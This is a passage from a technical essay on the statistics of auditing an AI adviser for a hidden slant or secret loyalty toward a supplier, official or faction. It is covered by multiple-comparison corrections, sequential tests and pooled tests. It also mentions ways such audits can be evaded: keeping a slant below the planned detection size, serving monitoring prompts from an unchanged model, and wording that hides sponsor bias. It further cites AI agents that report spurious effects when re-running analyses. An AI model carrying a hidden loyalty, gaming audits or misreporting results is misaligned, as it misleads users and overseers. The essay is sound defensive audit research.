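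### Analysing answers that belong together

Scenarios can also resemble one another. If a tester asks an AI model to turn one valve purchase into 20 variants, the 20 prompts may provide little more information than the original. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each family of related scenarios as the independent unit and allowing any degree of correlation among the answers within it. Miller calculated them for existing tests of language models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On a set of mathematics problems translated into many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

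A simpler method is to average the answers within each family and test only the averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which examines whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, did this with 42 groups of reworded prompts, one for each symptom. When groups are equal in size, the averages give almost exactly the clustered standard error, whatever the correlation within each group. The method therefore doesn't assume perfect correlation, which is the reason *Please Reach Out* gives for calling it conservative. Averaging is probably sufficient for a balanced audit with paired queries.

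Unbalanced audits may need a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the slant and the sources of noise together. For the purchasing adviser, the model would start with each scenario's baseline log-odds of recommending the cheaper offer. It would then add a constant, which measures the slant, when Arden's name is on that offer and subtract it when Brevik's is. The model treats the baselines as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its spread. A further term can let the slant vary between scenarios.

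In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, though they rely on more assumptions about the data.

Keller and colleagues also distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. An auditor has to choose which of these to measure. If the 1,000 scenarios are the only purchases that matter, differences between scenarios are not a source of error, and repeating prompts is as useful as any alternative. If the auditor wants to make a claim about purchases in general, the choice of scenarios adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models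 can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

A statistical model can't reliably estimate a source of variation from a handful of examples. In simulated data, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimated the variance between three AI models at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1. An auditor who tries only three or four phrasings of a prompt will get a similarly imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters.

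Hierarchical Bayesian models improve estimates for small groups by using data from the other groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. If an audit has 200 scenarios about valves and 15 about legal services, the model moves the uncertain legal estimate toward the overall average. This prevents a few odd answers from looking like a slant, but it can also hide a slant that exists only in legal services. The tester must also choose a prior, a statement made before seeing the data of which slants are plausible, and this choice can affect the result when there are few answers.

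The framework's equivalence test is unsuitable for clearing an adviser of slant. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent when the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. With little data, a wide interval can easily contain a narrower one, whether or not the models are equal. A margin fixed in advance, such as the 2 points in the previous section, is safer.

### The Dice Roll study

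Auditors of brand recommendations often repeat each prompt five times. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined whether that is enough, using five datasets with about 190,000 observations. It measured reliability, the share of the variation between average scores that reflects real differences between prompts rather than chance in sampling.

Reliability at five runs was 0.96 for the number of brands named in answers to 250 distinct questions. Żatuchin put five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts to Gemini, and reliability at five runs was 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The 250 questions differed so much that even one run was enough to distinguish them fairly well. The gift questions differed mainly in who would receive the present, and their averages were too close to distinguish with five runs.

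A paired query is more like the gift question, because only the names change. The figure of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that five repeats can reveal a slant in any one scenario. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each of two prompts detected a large difference (a Cliff's delta of 0.474) less than a quarter of the time. A slant of 2 points has a delta of 0.04, so detecting it in a single scenario would take about 2,450 repeats of each version, and the result would show nothing about other purchases. An audit is still possible when reliability is low, because the tester can estimate the average slant across many scenarios without measuring the slant in any one of them precisely.

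Żatuchin recommends a pilot of about ten runs, followed by a number of runs equal to four times the within-prompt variance divided by the between-prompt variance. This gives a reliability of 0.80. Under this rule, the 250 questions need one run and the gift questions need 56 runs, but the uncertainty range for the second figure starts at 19 and has no finite upper limit.

The paper's first version instead recommended fixed tiers of runs, based on reliabilities of 0.58 at five runs, 0.74 at ten and 0.81 at fifteen. Those figures came from synthetic data that the analysis notebook had used in place of the study data, and Żatuchin has withdrawn both the figures and the tiers. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product, and all five datasets come from Żatuchin's own earlier studies. The variance formula has some outside support, since it successfully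 predicted reliability in 37 of 39 cases on three datasets that other teams had collected, but none of those datasets concerned brands.

### When the model changes during the audit

These calculations assume that the same adviser answers every query. A large audit can take weeks, and a provider may change the model during that time without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where other software can access a model) for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, a four-week audit has about a 6 per cent chance of including a change.

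Changes to a model's system instructions matter more to an auditor than some other changes, because somebody could use them to add or remove a slant halfway through an audit. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on X received a version with altered system instructions, and its maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees.

Ordering the queries carefully offers some protection against changes in the adviser during the test. If the tester asks all the scenarios with Arden on the cheaper offer in the first week and all the swapped versions in the second, a change that makes the adviser favor cheaper offers more strongly will look like a preference for one supplier. The tester can prevent this by asking both versions within minutes of each other and taking the scenarios in random order. A slant of 4 points that begins halfway through the test will still look like a slant of 2, because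 the earlier answers dilute it.

Comparing the slant in the two halves of the audit is a weak test for such a change. The difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall slant, so an audit designed to detect a slant of 2 points can reliably detect only changes of 4 points or more. It is better to test whether the model itself has changed, and for that the tester should repeat identical prompts.

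Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the possible first words or word fragments in the reply. Their test compares the average log probabilities in two periods, then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to measure how often chance produces a difference at least as large. It can detect a single step of further training and would cost about 14 cents a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

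When an API doesn't return token probabilities, the tester can use the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The tester looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can make one of them come first every time. The researchers found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one of the changes matched a replacement the provider had announced. Although the method relies on repeating prompts, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

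Neither method shows whether a change affected the slant. A dishonest provider could also recognize the monitoring prompts and send them to an unchanged model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same concern about any test with unusual queries. A tester can make the monitoring harder to recognize by also repeating a few ordinary purchasing scenarios throughout the audit. If a change appears, it is safest to analyse the answers from before and after it separately. If the change falls in the middle of the audit, the smallest slant each half can detect is about 1.4 times as large as the smallest the full audit could detect.

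## Testing a list of possible beneficiaries

An auditor with no reason to suspect Arden in particular may test every party that could plausibly benefit. Suppose the list has 500 candidates and the adviser has no slant toward any of them. If the auditor tests each one at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 25 tests will falsely detect a slant. Roughly half of those will show a slant against the candidate, which may lead the auditor to suspect its rivals instead.

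Some of these false alarms will look convincing. With 4,900 answers per candidate, chance typically moves a candidate's share of the picks by 0.7 points, but the largest deviation among 500 candidates is usually about 2.3 points. An even-handed adviser will therefore seem to have a bigger slant than the 2 points the test was designed to find.

If the adviser does favour one of the 500 candidates and each test has 80 per cent power, the auditor can still expect 25 false reports and only 0.8 correct ones, so 97 per cent of the reports are false. The *Supplement to "Reasonable Doubt"* (Kline and Walters, 2021) proves a general version of this for employers suspected of discrimination. As the share of employers that discriminate approaches zero, the share of an ordinary test's accusations that are false approaches 100 per cent. A search for a secret loyalty is close to that extreme, because a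 model with a hidden beneficiary probably has only one.

### Three corrections on one set of results

A correction can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm on the list, and the Bonferroni and Holm procedures limit it. The false discovery rate is the share of reported candidates that the advice does not favor, averaged over many audits, with an audit that reports no candidates counted as zero. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defined this rate and gave a procedure that limits it.

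Suppose an auditor tests ten suppliers, each against invented rivals, and sorts the results by P value. A supplier's P value has to be at or below a cut-off that depends on the procedure:

| Supplier | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Brevik | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
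| D | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| G | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| H | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| I | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

With no correction, the auditor would report the first six suppliers.

The Bonferroni procedure divides the 5 per cent false-alarm limit by the number of tests, so each of the ten suppliers has to pass at 0.5 per cent, and only Arden does. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests cannot be more than the sum of their separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 per cent.

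Holm's procedure starts with the smallest P value. The auditor compares Arden's with 0.05/10, then Brevik's with 0.05/9, or 0.0056, and both pass. C's exceeds 0.05/8, so the auditor stops and reports Arden and Brevik. The cut-off can be relaxed after the first step because at most nine innocent candidates remain if the report on Arden is correct, and if it is wrong, the false alarm has already happened.

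The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives each supplier a cut-off of 0.05 times its rank, divided by ten. The auditor starts with J, at the bottom of the table, and moves up until a supplier's P value is at or below its cut-off. This first happens at E, which has a P value of 0.024 and a cut-off of 0.025. The auditor then reports E and every supplier above it in the table, including D, even though D's P value exceeds its own cut-off.

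Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their new procedure with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. Three differences, all in allergic reactions and bleeding, were statistically significant under the Bonferroni procedure. The difference in deaths was also significant under the new procedure.

### An accusation or a shortlist

A false accusation of secret loyalty could seriously harm a firm or an official, even if every other name in the report is correct. An auditor who intends to accuse anyone should therefore control the family-wise error rate. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives a similar reason for controlling it in product tests at Spotify, where each false positive leads a team to release a change that does nothing.

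Benjamini and Hochberg intended their procedure for uses such as screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a second round of tests can weed out false leads. It also suits an auditor who is drawing up a shortlist and will recheck every name on it with fresh queries before accusing anyone.

If the adviser favours nobody, every report is false, so the two error rates are equal. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives weaker protection against false positives when one slant is real. If an audit reports one innocent party along with the guilty one, only half of its reports are false, so almost 10 per cent of audits can make this error while the average false share stays below 5 per cent. Schultzberg simulated 10, 100 and 1,000 tests with one real effect among them, and the procedure gave at least one false positive 8.8 to 9.6 per cent of the time.

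Ordinary favouritism weakens the protection further. Suppose the adviser favours 100 of the 500 firms on a list because they are famous, and the audit is large enough to detect nearly all of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off then rises to about 0.01, and about four of the other 400 firms will pass it by chance. The false discovery rate is still below 5 per cent, but the auditor cannot tell which reports are false.

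The standard guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. If the auditor makes the suppliers compete with one another, each pick for Arden counts against Brevik, so the tests are negatively related. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, allows for this. With ten tests it divides the cut-offs by about 2.9, and in the example it reports only Arden. The Bonferroni and Holm procedures are valid however the tests are related.

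In a search for one hidden beneficiary, the more lenient procedures detect little that Bonferroni misses. In Schultzberg's simulations of eight independent tests, Benjamini–Hochberg was 4.7 percentage points more likely than Bonferroni to find at least one effect when all eight were real, but only 0.8 points more likely when one was. Holm has no advantage here because its first cut-off is the same as Bonferroni's.

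Holm is still the better choice if the auditor only has to name suspects, since it never identifies fewer than Bonferroni. But an accusation should also include the size of the slant. Bonferroni provides a confidence interval for every candidate, whereas Holm's intervals give no numerical range for the candidates it identifies. Spotify's testing platform supports only Bonferroni for this reason.

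### What a longer list costs

Reaching a stricter cut-off takes more queries. If the auditor kept 4,900 answers per candidate and applied a Bonferroni correction for 500 candidates, the power to detect a slant of 2 points would fall from 80 per cent to 14 per cent. The table shows what is needed to restore 80 per cent power. The last two columns are for single choices and a slant of 2 points.

| Candidates | Cut-off for each P value | Queries per candidate, compared with one suspect | Answers per candidate | Total answers |
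|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 times | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 2.0 times | 9,700 | 240,000 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 2.9 times | 14,000 | 7 million |
| 2,000 | 0.000025 | 3.3 times | 16,000 | 32 million |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 3.7 times | 18,300 | 183 million |

The third column grows slowly because chance deviations become much rarer as they get larger. An even-handed adviser strays at least 1.96 standard deviations from an even split once in 20 tests, and at least 4.22 standard deviations once in 40,000. The auditor can therefore make false alarms 2,000 times rarer by slightly more than doubling the cut-off.

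The chance of a deviation beyond z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting that chance to 0.05/m, where m is the number of candidates, makes z² grow roughly as 2 ln m. *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019) proves that the ratio of the squared Bonferroni cut-off to 2 ln m approaches one as m grows. The sample size for 80 per cent power is proportional to (z + 0.84)², so it grows roughly with the logarithm of m. Making the list ten times as long adds about 3,300 answers to the sample needed for each candidate.

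Geneticists worked this out when they began to test large numbers of genes for links to disease. Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, calculated that going from one comparison to 100,000 raises the required sample less than sixfold. For matched pairs, *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) gives a required sample of 787 pairs for one hypothesis and 1,713 for 50, a ratio of 2.18, which is the same ratio that the formula behind the table gives.

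Witte and colleagues warn that the bell curve becomes a less accurate approximation at extreme cut-offs. An auditor who counts picks can avoid that problem by using exact binomial probabilities. A mistaken standard error is a more serious problem. Suppose the auditor has overlooked some of the correlation between repeats, so the true standard error is 20 per cent larger than calculated. With one suspect, the false alarm rate rises from 5 per cent to about 10. With 2,000 candidates and the Bonferroni cut-off, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 per cent to almost 60. A long list therefore requires more careful analysis as well as more queries.

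The total in the last column grows much faster than the number of answers per candidate because each candidate needs its own queries. For 2,000 candidates, the correction multiplies the total by 3.3, while the separate queries multiply it by 2,000. Sharing queries among several candidates would therefore reduce the total far more than a better correction would.

### How short the list can be

Banerjee's short list of about 25 principals covers senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and US-allied governments, as well as the leaders of AI companies. Adding technical insiders, most of them low-priority, brings the number to between 500 and 2,000. Banerjee argues that an auditor can test the model for loyalty to each name in turn, whereas accidental misalignment can take too many forms to list.

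The table supports this optimism for the shorter list, since collecting 240,000 answers is feasible. Testing the longer list is feasible if the slant is large. Testing 2,000 candidates would take about 1.3 million answers for a 10-point slant, but 32 million for a 2-point slant.

The list's completeness is more doubtful. Banerjee is mainly concerned with loyalties that would help a small group seize power, and a list of officials and executives fits that threat. It fits slanted commercial or political advice less well, because the beneficiary may be a firm or a faction. If Arden bribes an engineer at an AI company to plant a slant, the longer list includes the engineer but not Arden. A purchasing adviser might choose among thousands of suppliers, and testing 10,000 of them separately would take 183 million answers.

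A party on the list may also benefit through somebody who is not on it. For example, an official could profit from contracts that go to a relative's company or a state-owned manufacturer. Putting the official's name into scenarios would not reveal a slant toward those companies, even with unlimited queries. If each of the 25 principals had 20 plausible proxies, the auditor would have another 500 candidates to test, which would require about 7 million answers.

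A model can favour a beneficiary without naming it. One of Banerjee's examples is a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that nudges users toward North Korea's view of sanctions and nuclear policy. An auditor could write scenarios in which one policy suits North Korea, but would have no names to swap. An even-handed adviser would have no reason to split its answers equally between the policies, so the auditor would need a reference model for comparison.

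Even a complete list of possible beneficiaries would not guarantee detection. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, giving the auditor the principal's name raised the detection rate only modestly.

### Spending the false alarm budget unevenly

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that the correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on the number of other tests. If Arden wins 52 per cent of the picks, its result is the same whether the auditor also tested 24 other firms or 1,999. The objection is strong if the auditor already had a reason to suspect Arden, such as evidence of a payment to an engineer who trained the model, but much weaker if the auditor noticed Arden only because it had the smallest P value on a long list.

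Auditors can allow for prior suspicion by giving more likely candidates a larger share of the 5 per cent. Roeder and Wasserman (2009) review this method in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* and trace it to Holm's work in 1979. The auditor assigns each candidate a weight, and the weights must average one. A candidate with weight w must meet a cut-off of w × 0.05/m. The cut-offs still add up to 5 per cent, so the family-wise rate remains controlled.

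Suppose the auditor has 25 prime suspects and 500 less likely ones. Equal treatment gives all 525 a cut-off of about 0.000095. The auditor could instead spend half the budget on each group, which gives the prime suspects a cut-off of 0.001 and the others 0.00005. The chance of detecting a slant of 2 points changes as follows:

| Answers per candidate | Equal budget | Prime suspect, uneven budget | Less likely suspect, uneven budget |
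|---|---|---|---|
| 14,100 | 80% | 93% | 75% |
| 9,700 | 51% | 74% | 45% |

Detection improves by 13 or 23 points for the prime suspects and falls by only 5 or 6 points for the rest. The loss is small because the cut-off falls by only about half for the less likely suspects, while it becomes more than ten times as high for the prime suspects. Roeder and Wasserman prove that this holds generally when a few candidates have large weights and the others have weights close to one. Detection therefore falls only slightly if the auditor picks the wrong prime suspects, or if an attacker learns the weights and chooses an unlikely beneficiary.

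Roeder, Devlin and Wasserman, in *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, sort the tests into groups and use the results to set each group's weight. In their simulation of 10,000 tests, 100 of which had a real effect, power rose by 14 percentage points when the groups separated real effects from null ones almost perfectly, and fell by up to 5 points when the grouping was poor. But this method relies on finding several real effects in the same group, and a secret loyalty probably has one beneficiary, so the auditor would do better to set the weights in advance, based on who had access to the training systems and who stood to gain.

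### Tests that nobody counts

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests, meaning the number of results that could each lead to an accusation on their own. If an auditor tests 25 candidates in four kinds of purchase and accuses any party favoured in at least one of them, that makes 100 tests. If the auditor accuses a party only when all four show a slant, the number stays at 25, because an extra condition can only make a false accusation rarer. Schultzberg applies the same reasoning to an experiment with two measures of success and ten safety checks that must all pass, where the correct divisor is two rather than twelve.

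Choices in the analysis are harder to count. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for researchers who run only one analysis, if they would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. Suppose an auditor sees that Arden leads on valves but not on pumps, and decides in good faith to test only valves because a slant would matter there. If Arden had led on pumps instead, the auditor might have found an equally good reason to test only pumps. The report contains only one test, but its false alarm rate is close to 10 per cent.

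Auditors who test AI systems have unusually many choices about how to run and analyze the tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, the model, the sampling settings, how to treat failed answers, how to extract a choice from the text and how to measure the result. An auditor with three wordings, two temperatures, two ways to count refusals and the option of leaving out lopsided scenarios has 24 possible analyses for each candidate, or 600 for a list of 25.

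AI models make the same mistake when they analyse data. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They could revise their method over ten rounds and saw the P value each time. Depending on the model, they reported an effect in 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of the experiments, instead of the expected 5 per cent. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40 per cent of the time. The models' rate was lower, presumably because their ten analyses used the same data and resembled one another. When the models had to commit to each method before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9 per cent.

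Changing the prompt can shift results by far more than a slant of 2 points would. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a test in which the model Mistral labelled 37.1 per cent of texts as opposed to abortion with one reasonable prompt and 53.9 per cent with another. A paired query removes any effect of the wording that is the same for both names, but the slant itself may be stronger with some wordings than with others. An auditor who tries several wordings and reports the strongest result will exaggerate the slant.

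Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models about 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1 per cent of cases, a model did not give the same answer to all five. Some of this variation was ordinary randomness, since answers varied in 10.5 per cent of cases with three wordings and in 6.3 per cent with three identical prompts. They also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of queries across a wider set of prompts. A bias score from a single prompt template differed from the average over 18 test conditions by 10.6 points, and one from randomly chosen templates differed by 1.9.

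Assigning wordings to scenarios at random gives a more accurate estimate and leaves the auditor no wording to choose afterwards. The auditor can fix the other choices in writing before the first query, along with the list of candidates and their weights. If some choices must stay open, the auditor can list the alternatives in advance and correct for all of them. Because the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, correcting for 600 analyses instead of 25 requires about 48 per cent more queries. If the auditor thinks of a new idea after seeing the results, testing it requires new answers, which are easier to get from an AI adviser than from most research subjects.

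## Searching without knowing whom to suspect

Testing 2,000 candidates for a slant of 2 points took 32 million answers in the previous section, mainly because each candidate needed its own queries. An auditor with no suspect can often manage with fewer, depending on what the audit has to establish. A ministry deciding whether to use an adviser may only need to know that it favours somebody, while someone making an accusation needs to name the beneficiary. A customer deciding which past purchases to review also needs to know which topics the slant affects.

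Detecting a slant can take far fewer answers than naming the beneficiaries, but only if the adviser favours several parties. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) reviews the limits of both tasks for very long lists measured in a single round. If the adviser favours ten of 10,000 candidates equally, these limits imply that reliably naming the ten takes about three times as many answers per candidate as detecting that somebody benefits. With a single beneficiary, the likely case for a secret loyalty, the two limits are the same, so an auditor who can detect the slant can usually name the beneficiary.

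Knowing when a loyalty operates may not make up for not knowing whom it serves. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, standard questioning failed even when the auditors knew what activated the loyalty, though that loyalty was far narrower than a slant in everyday advice.

### Open questions

An open question, such as "Can you recommend a valve supplier?", names no candidate, so every answer is evidence about all suppliers at once, including those the auditor has never heard of. But nobody knows how often an even-handed adviser would name a supplier such as Arden, because suppliers differ in merit and fame. The auditor therefore has to put the same questions to a reference model and compare the answers.

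If Arden appears in a share p₁ of the reference model's answers and p₂ of the suspect's, the number of answers needed from each model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose the slant raises Arden's share by a tenth, which is roughly what the logistic model predicts for an adviser that picks Arden over an equal rival 52.4 times in 100. The last column of the table is Bonferroni-corrected for 2,000 candidates.

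| Arden's share, reference model | Arden's share, suspect | Answers from each model, one suspect | Answers from each model, 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 | 21,000 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 81,000 | 263,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.055% | 3.3 million | 10.7 million |

If the beneficiary is well known, open questions require far fewer answers than testing each supplier separately. Separate tests of 2,000 suppliers take about 22 million answers. For a supplier named in 2 per cent of answers, open questions can detect the same slant with about half a million answers from the two models together. But if each answer names one supplier, no more than 50 suppliers can have a share that large, and the average share among 2,000 is 0.05 per cent. For a supplier with that average share, open questions require about 21 million answers, almost as many as separate tests.

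Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, find that having to estimate the baseline doubles the detection threshold when every category has a high count. Here, that doubles the number of answers needed from the suspect. An auditor who can run the reference model cheaply can reduce this number by collecting more answers from the reference model. With four times as many answers from the reference model as from the suspect, the number needed from the suspect in the second row falls from 81,000 to about 50,000.

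Asking for several names per answer raises every supplier's share, but it complicates the count. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) asks for up to five software products and counts any appearance of a brand's name, including negative remarks, so a warning against Arden would add to Arden's count. Mentions in the same answer also depend on one another. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by grouping 37,500 observations, one for each combination of answer and brand, into 250 clusters by question.

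The auditor also has to decide whether to ask models to name, choose or recommend a brand. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked 102 models all three kinds of question in 42 product categories. A model may name the most famous brand but recommend another, so an audit of advice should ask for a recommendation. Each model answered each version eight times per category, which can show its usual choice but not a rise in a brand's share from 2 to 2.2 per cent. For longer replies, the study's rules for extracting the chosen brand agreed with a human reader 87 to 97 per cent of the time. Extraction errors weaken the evidence but do not create a false slant if they affect both models equally.

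An auditor's careful wording can hide the slant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the slant toward sponsors in all of them. An auditor who asks for a neat comparison may therefore clear an adviser that favors a sponsor whenever customers ask casually.

### Dropping unlikely candidates early

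Most candidates on a list are not being favoured, and a rough test is enough to rule out most of these. Suppose the auditor uses one-sided tests to look for a slant of 2 points toward any of 2,000 candidates. A single round of testing with a Bonferroni correction takes about 15,000 answers per candidate, or 30 million in total.

The auditor could instead work in two stages:

1. Collect 4,100 answers for each candidate and keep those whose results would occur by chance at most one time in ten. About 200 innocent candidates survive, and a real beneficiary survives 90 per cent of the time. This stage takes 8.2 million answers.
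2. Collect about 14,200 new answers for each survivor and apply a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests. A real beneficiary passes 90 per cent of the time. This stage takes 2.8 million answers.

The total is 11 million, and the chance of finding the beneficiary is 81 per cent. The second stage has to use fresh answers because the 200 remaining candidates passed the first stage partly by luck. With fresh answers, the correction only has to cover those 200.

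Adding more stages doesn't always help. Haupt and colleagues analyse a procedure that measures every candidate roughly, drops those with results below zero (about half of the innocent ones) and repeats. Malloy and Nowak (2012), in *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery*, study a similar method that collects the same number of answers per remaining candidate in each round. For the 2,000 suppliers, it would need 16 rounds with about 3,000 answers per remaining supplier in each. Because about half the suppliers drop out each round, the total is about 12 million answers. That is no better than two stages, but the auditor can set the cut-off without knowing the size of the slant, because it is an even split. Malloy and Nowak compare their method with the search for extraterrestrial signals, where astronomers check a star and frequency up to five times and move on at the first failure.

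The auditor saves the most answers by deciding after each one whether to continue. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does this for each candidate by updating a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be with a 2-point slant than with none. Each pick for Arden multiplies the ratio by 1.04, and each pick for the rival multiplies it by 0.96. The auditor dismisses Arden if the ratio falls to 0.2 and accuses it if the ratio reaches 32,000, a limit set high to account for testing 2,000 candidates. By Wald's approximation, testing an innocent candidate takes about 2,000 answers on average, and testing a beneficiary with a 2-point slant takes about 10,000. The whole search takes about 4 million answers, less than a seventh of the single-round total.

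With a single beneficiary, the average number of answers per candidate barely depends on the length of the list. A longer list raises the threshold for an accusation, but few candidates get near it. Malloy and Nowak prove more generally that reliable identification requires a number of answers per candidate that grows with the logarithm of the list's length in a fixed design, but with the logarithm of the number of beneficiaries in a sequential one. Cleverer designs would probably help little, since *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) derives limits for any adaptive search and shows that known procedures nearly reach them.

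The ratio test depends on guessing the size of the slant correctly. If the auditor plans for 2 points and the real slant is 1, the ratio drifts in neither direction. The test then takes about 10,000 answers on average for that candidate and detects the slant only about 13 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the planned size can keep the slant below it.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

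An auditor with one suspect may also want to stop early. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary P value will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find.

"Testing by betting" avoids this problem. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each answer before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the adviser were even-handed. Betting 4 per cent of the money on Arden each time multiplies it by 1.04 after a win and 0.96 after a loss, as in Wald's test. If the adviser is even-handed, no strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore report a slant as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars, however many answers that takes, with a false alarm rate of at most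 5 per cent.

With a slant of 2 points, the bets reach 20 dollars after about 3,700 answers on average. But the number varies a lot, and an auditor who wants 80 per cent power has to be ready to collect about 5,400, compared with 3,900 for a one-sided test with a fixed sample size. Early stopping is most useful when the slant is larger than expected. With a slant of 10 points, the same bets reach 20 dollars after about 400 answers.

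Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to compare a suspect model with a baseline in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A small neural network learned from earlier answers how to bet on the next ones. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tested whether the method could detect the change from the toxicity of their answers. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80 per cent of cases with up to 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. These changes were presumably much larger than a slant of 2 points.

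The method also has a tolerance setting so that it doesn't flag harmless updates. This setting is risky for a search like this one, because a tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary updates may also allow the slant.

### Pooling the firms of one faction

If the beneficiary is a state or a faction, its advantage may be spread over many firms. Suppose an auditor suspects a state with ties to 100 suppliers. The auditor can test the suppliers as a group rather than one by one, by writing scenarios in which one of the 100 competes with an outsider and checking whether the AI recommends the state's suppliers more than half the time overall.

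If the adviser favours all 100 firms by 2 points, this takes 4,900 answers in total, or 49 per firm. If it favours only a share f of the firms, the average slant falls to 2f points, so the total rises to 4,900/f². The table compares this method with testing every firm separately and reporting a slant if any of them passes the Bonferroni cut-off. Both methods have 80 per cent power.

| Firms favoured, out of 100 | Total answers, pooled | Total answers, tested separately |
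|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,900 | 112,000 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 165,000 |
| 10 | 490,000 | 372,000 |
| 1 | 49 million | 1.2 million |

Pooling loses its advantage at around ten firms, which is the square root of 100. The square root matters because, as Donoho and Jin (2004) note in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, noise hides the real effects in any overall sum if there are fewer of them than the square root of the number of tests.

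An accurate list of members matters more than a long one, because adding 100 unconnected firms to a list of 100 favoured ones quadruples the total number of answers needed. With accurate lists, pooling partly solves the problem of proxies. If the adviser favours every company in the guilty official's group, testing the 500 possible proxies of 25 officials as 25 groups takes about 240,000 answers instead of 7 million.

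### Choosing a statistic when nobody knows how many parties benefit

Pooling works only if the auditor can guess the group. Otherwise, the auditor can test every candidate and combine the results. The best way to combine them depends on how many parties the adviser favours.

One option is to look only at the largest deviation, which amounts to a Bonferroni test. Another is to square every candidate's deviation and add them up, so that many small deviations count together and those in opposite directions don't cancel. For 10,000 candidates and a slant of 2 points, 80 per cent power takes approximately:

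| Parties favoured, out of 10,000 | Answers per candidate, largest deviation | Answers per candidate, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
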